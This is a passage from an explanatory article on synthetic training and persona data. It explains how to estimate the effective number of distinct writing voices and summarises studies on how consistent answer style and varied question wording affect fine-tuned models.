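For style, the most useful summary is the effective number of distinguishable voices. To estimate it, the developer splits each persona's text into two batches and measures how far apart two batches by one persona usually are. Personas that are no further apart than this count as one voice. If pᵢ is the share of personas in group i, the effective number is

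exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Three equal groups of personas count as 3 voices, but groups of 900, 50 and 50 count as only about 1.5, because 90% of the personas share one voice.

The result depends on how the program forms the groups and on the amount of text, since longer samples reveal smaller differences. The figure for the personas therefore means little unless it is compared with the figure for the same number of people. The Vendi Score doesn't require groups, but it depends heavily on the embedding. For example, two equally common and perfectly consistent voices count as only 1.2 voices if the cosine similarity between them is 0.9.

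The developer can then repeat the calculation with 100, 300 and 1,000 personas. If the number of voices stops rising for the personas but keeps rising for people, adding more personas of the same kind won't make the writing more diverse, but adding style rules to the prompts or using a second model might.

### When one style is harmless

In *SCAR*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2024) found that a consistent style can improve training data. They fine-tuned small models on three kinds of answers: human-written answers, GPT-3.5's rewrites of them, and GPT-3.5's own answers. The table gives the percentage of coding tasks that the resulting model solved and, for general questions, how often a judge preferred its answer to GPT-4's.

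| Training answers | Coding tasks solved | Preferred to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 26.6 | 1.9 |
| Human, rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 29.8 | 3.6 |
| GPT-3.5's own | 31.0 | 5.7 |

The rewritten answers are the best test of style because they kept most of the human content and were of similar quality. The judge for the general questions was a language model and may have preferred AI-like prose. Such a preference can't explain the coding results, because the researchers tested those answers by running the code. But consistency didn't make up for poor content. When a weaker model wrote its own coding answers, they were just as uniform but much less accurate, and training on them worked no better than training on the human answers.

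An assistant needs only one manner of answering, so its training answers can share a style while the users' questions vary. NVIDIA varied the questions for its Nemotron models, early versions of which gained or lost up to 15 percentage points when the same question was reworded. Greco and colleagues report that training with 75% varied and 25% standard instructions roughly halved this sensitivity.

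A shared writing style does no harm in a survey with numbered answers, so the developer can concentrate on how much the simulated people's opinions vary. Style does matter if they write comments, complaints or forum posts that someone will use to test a product or train a classifier.
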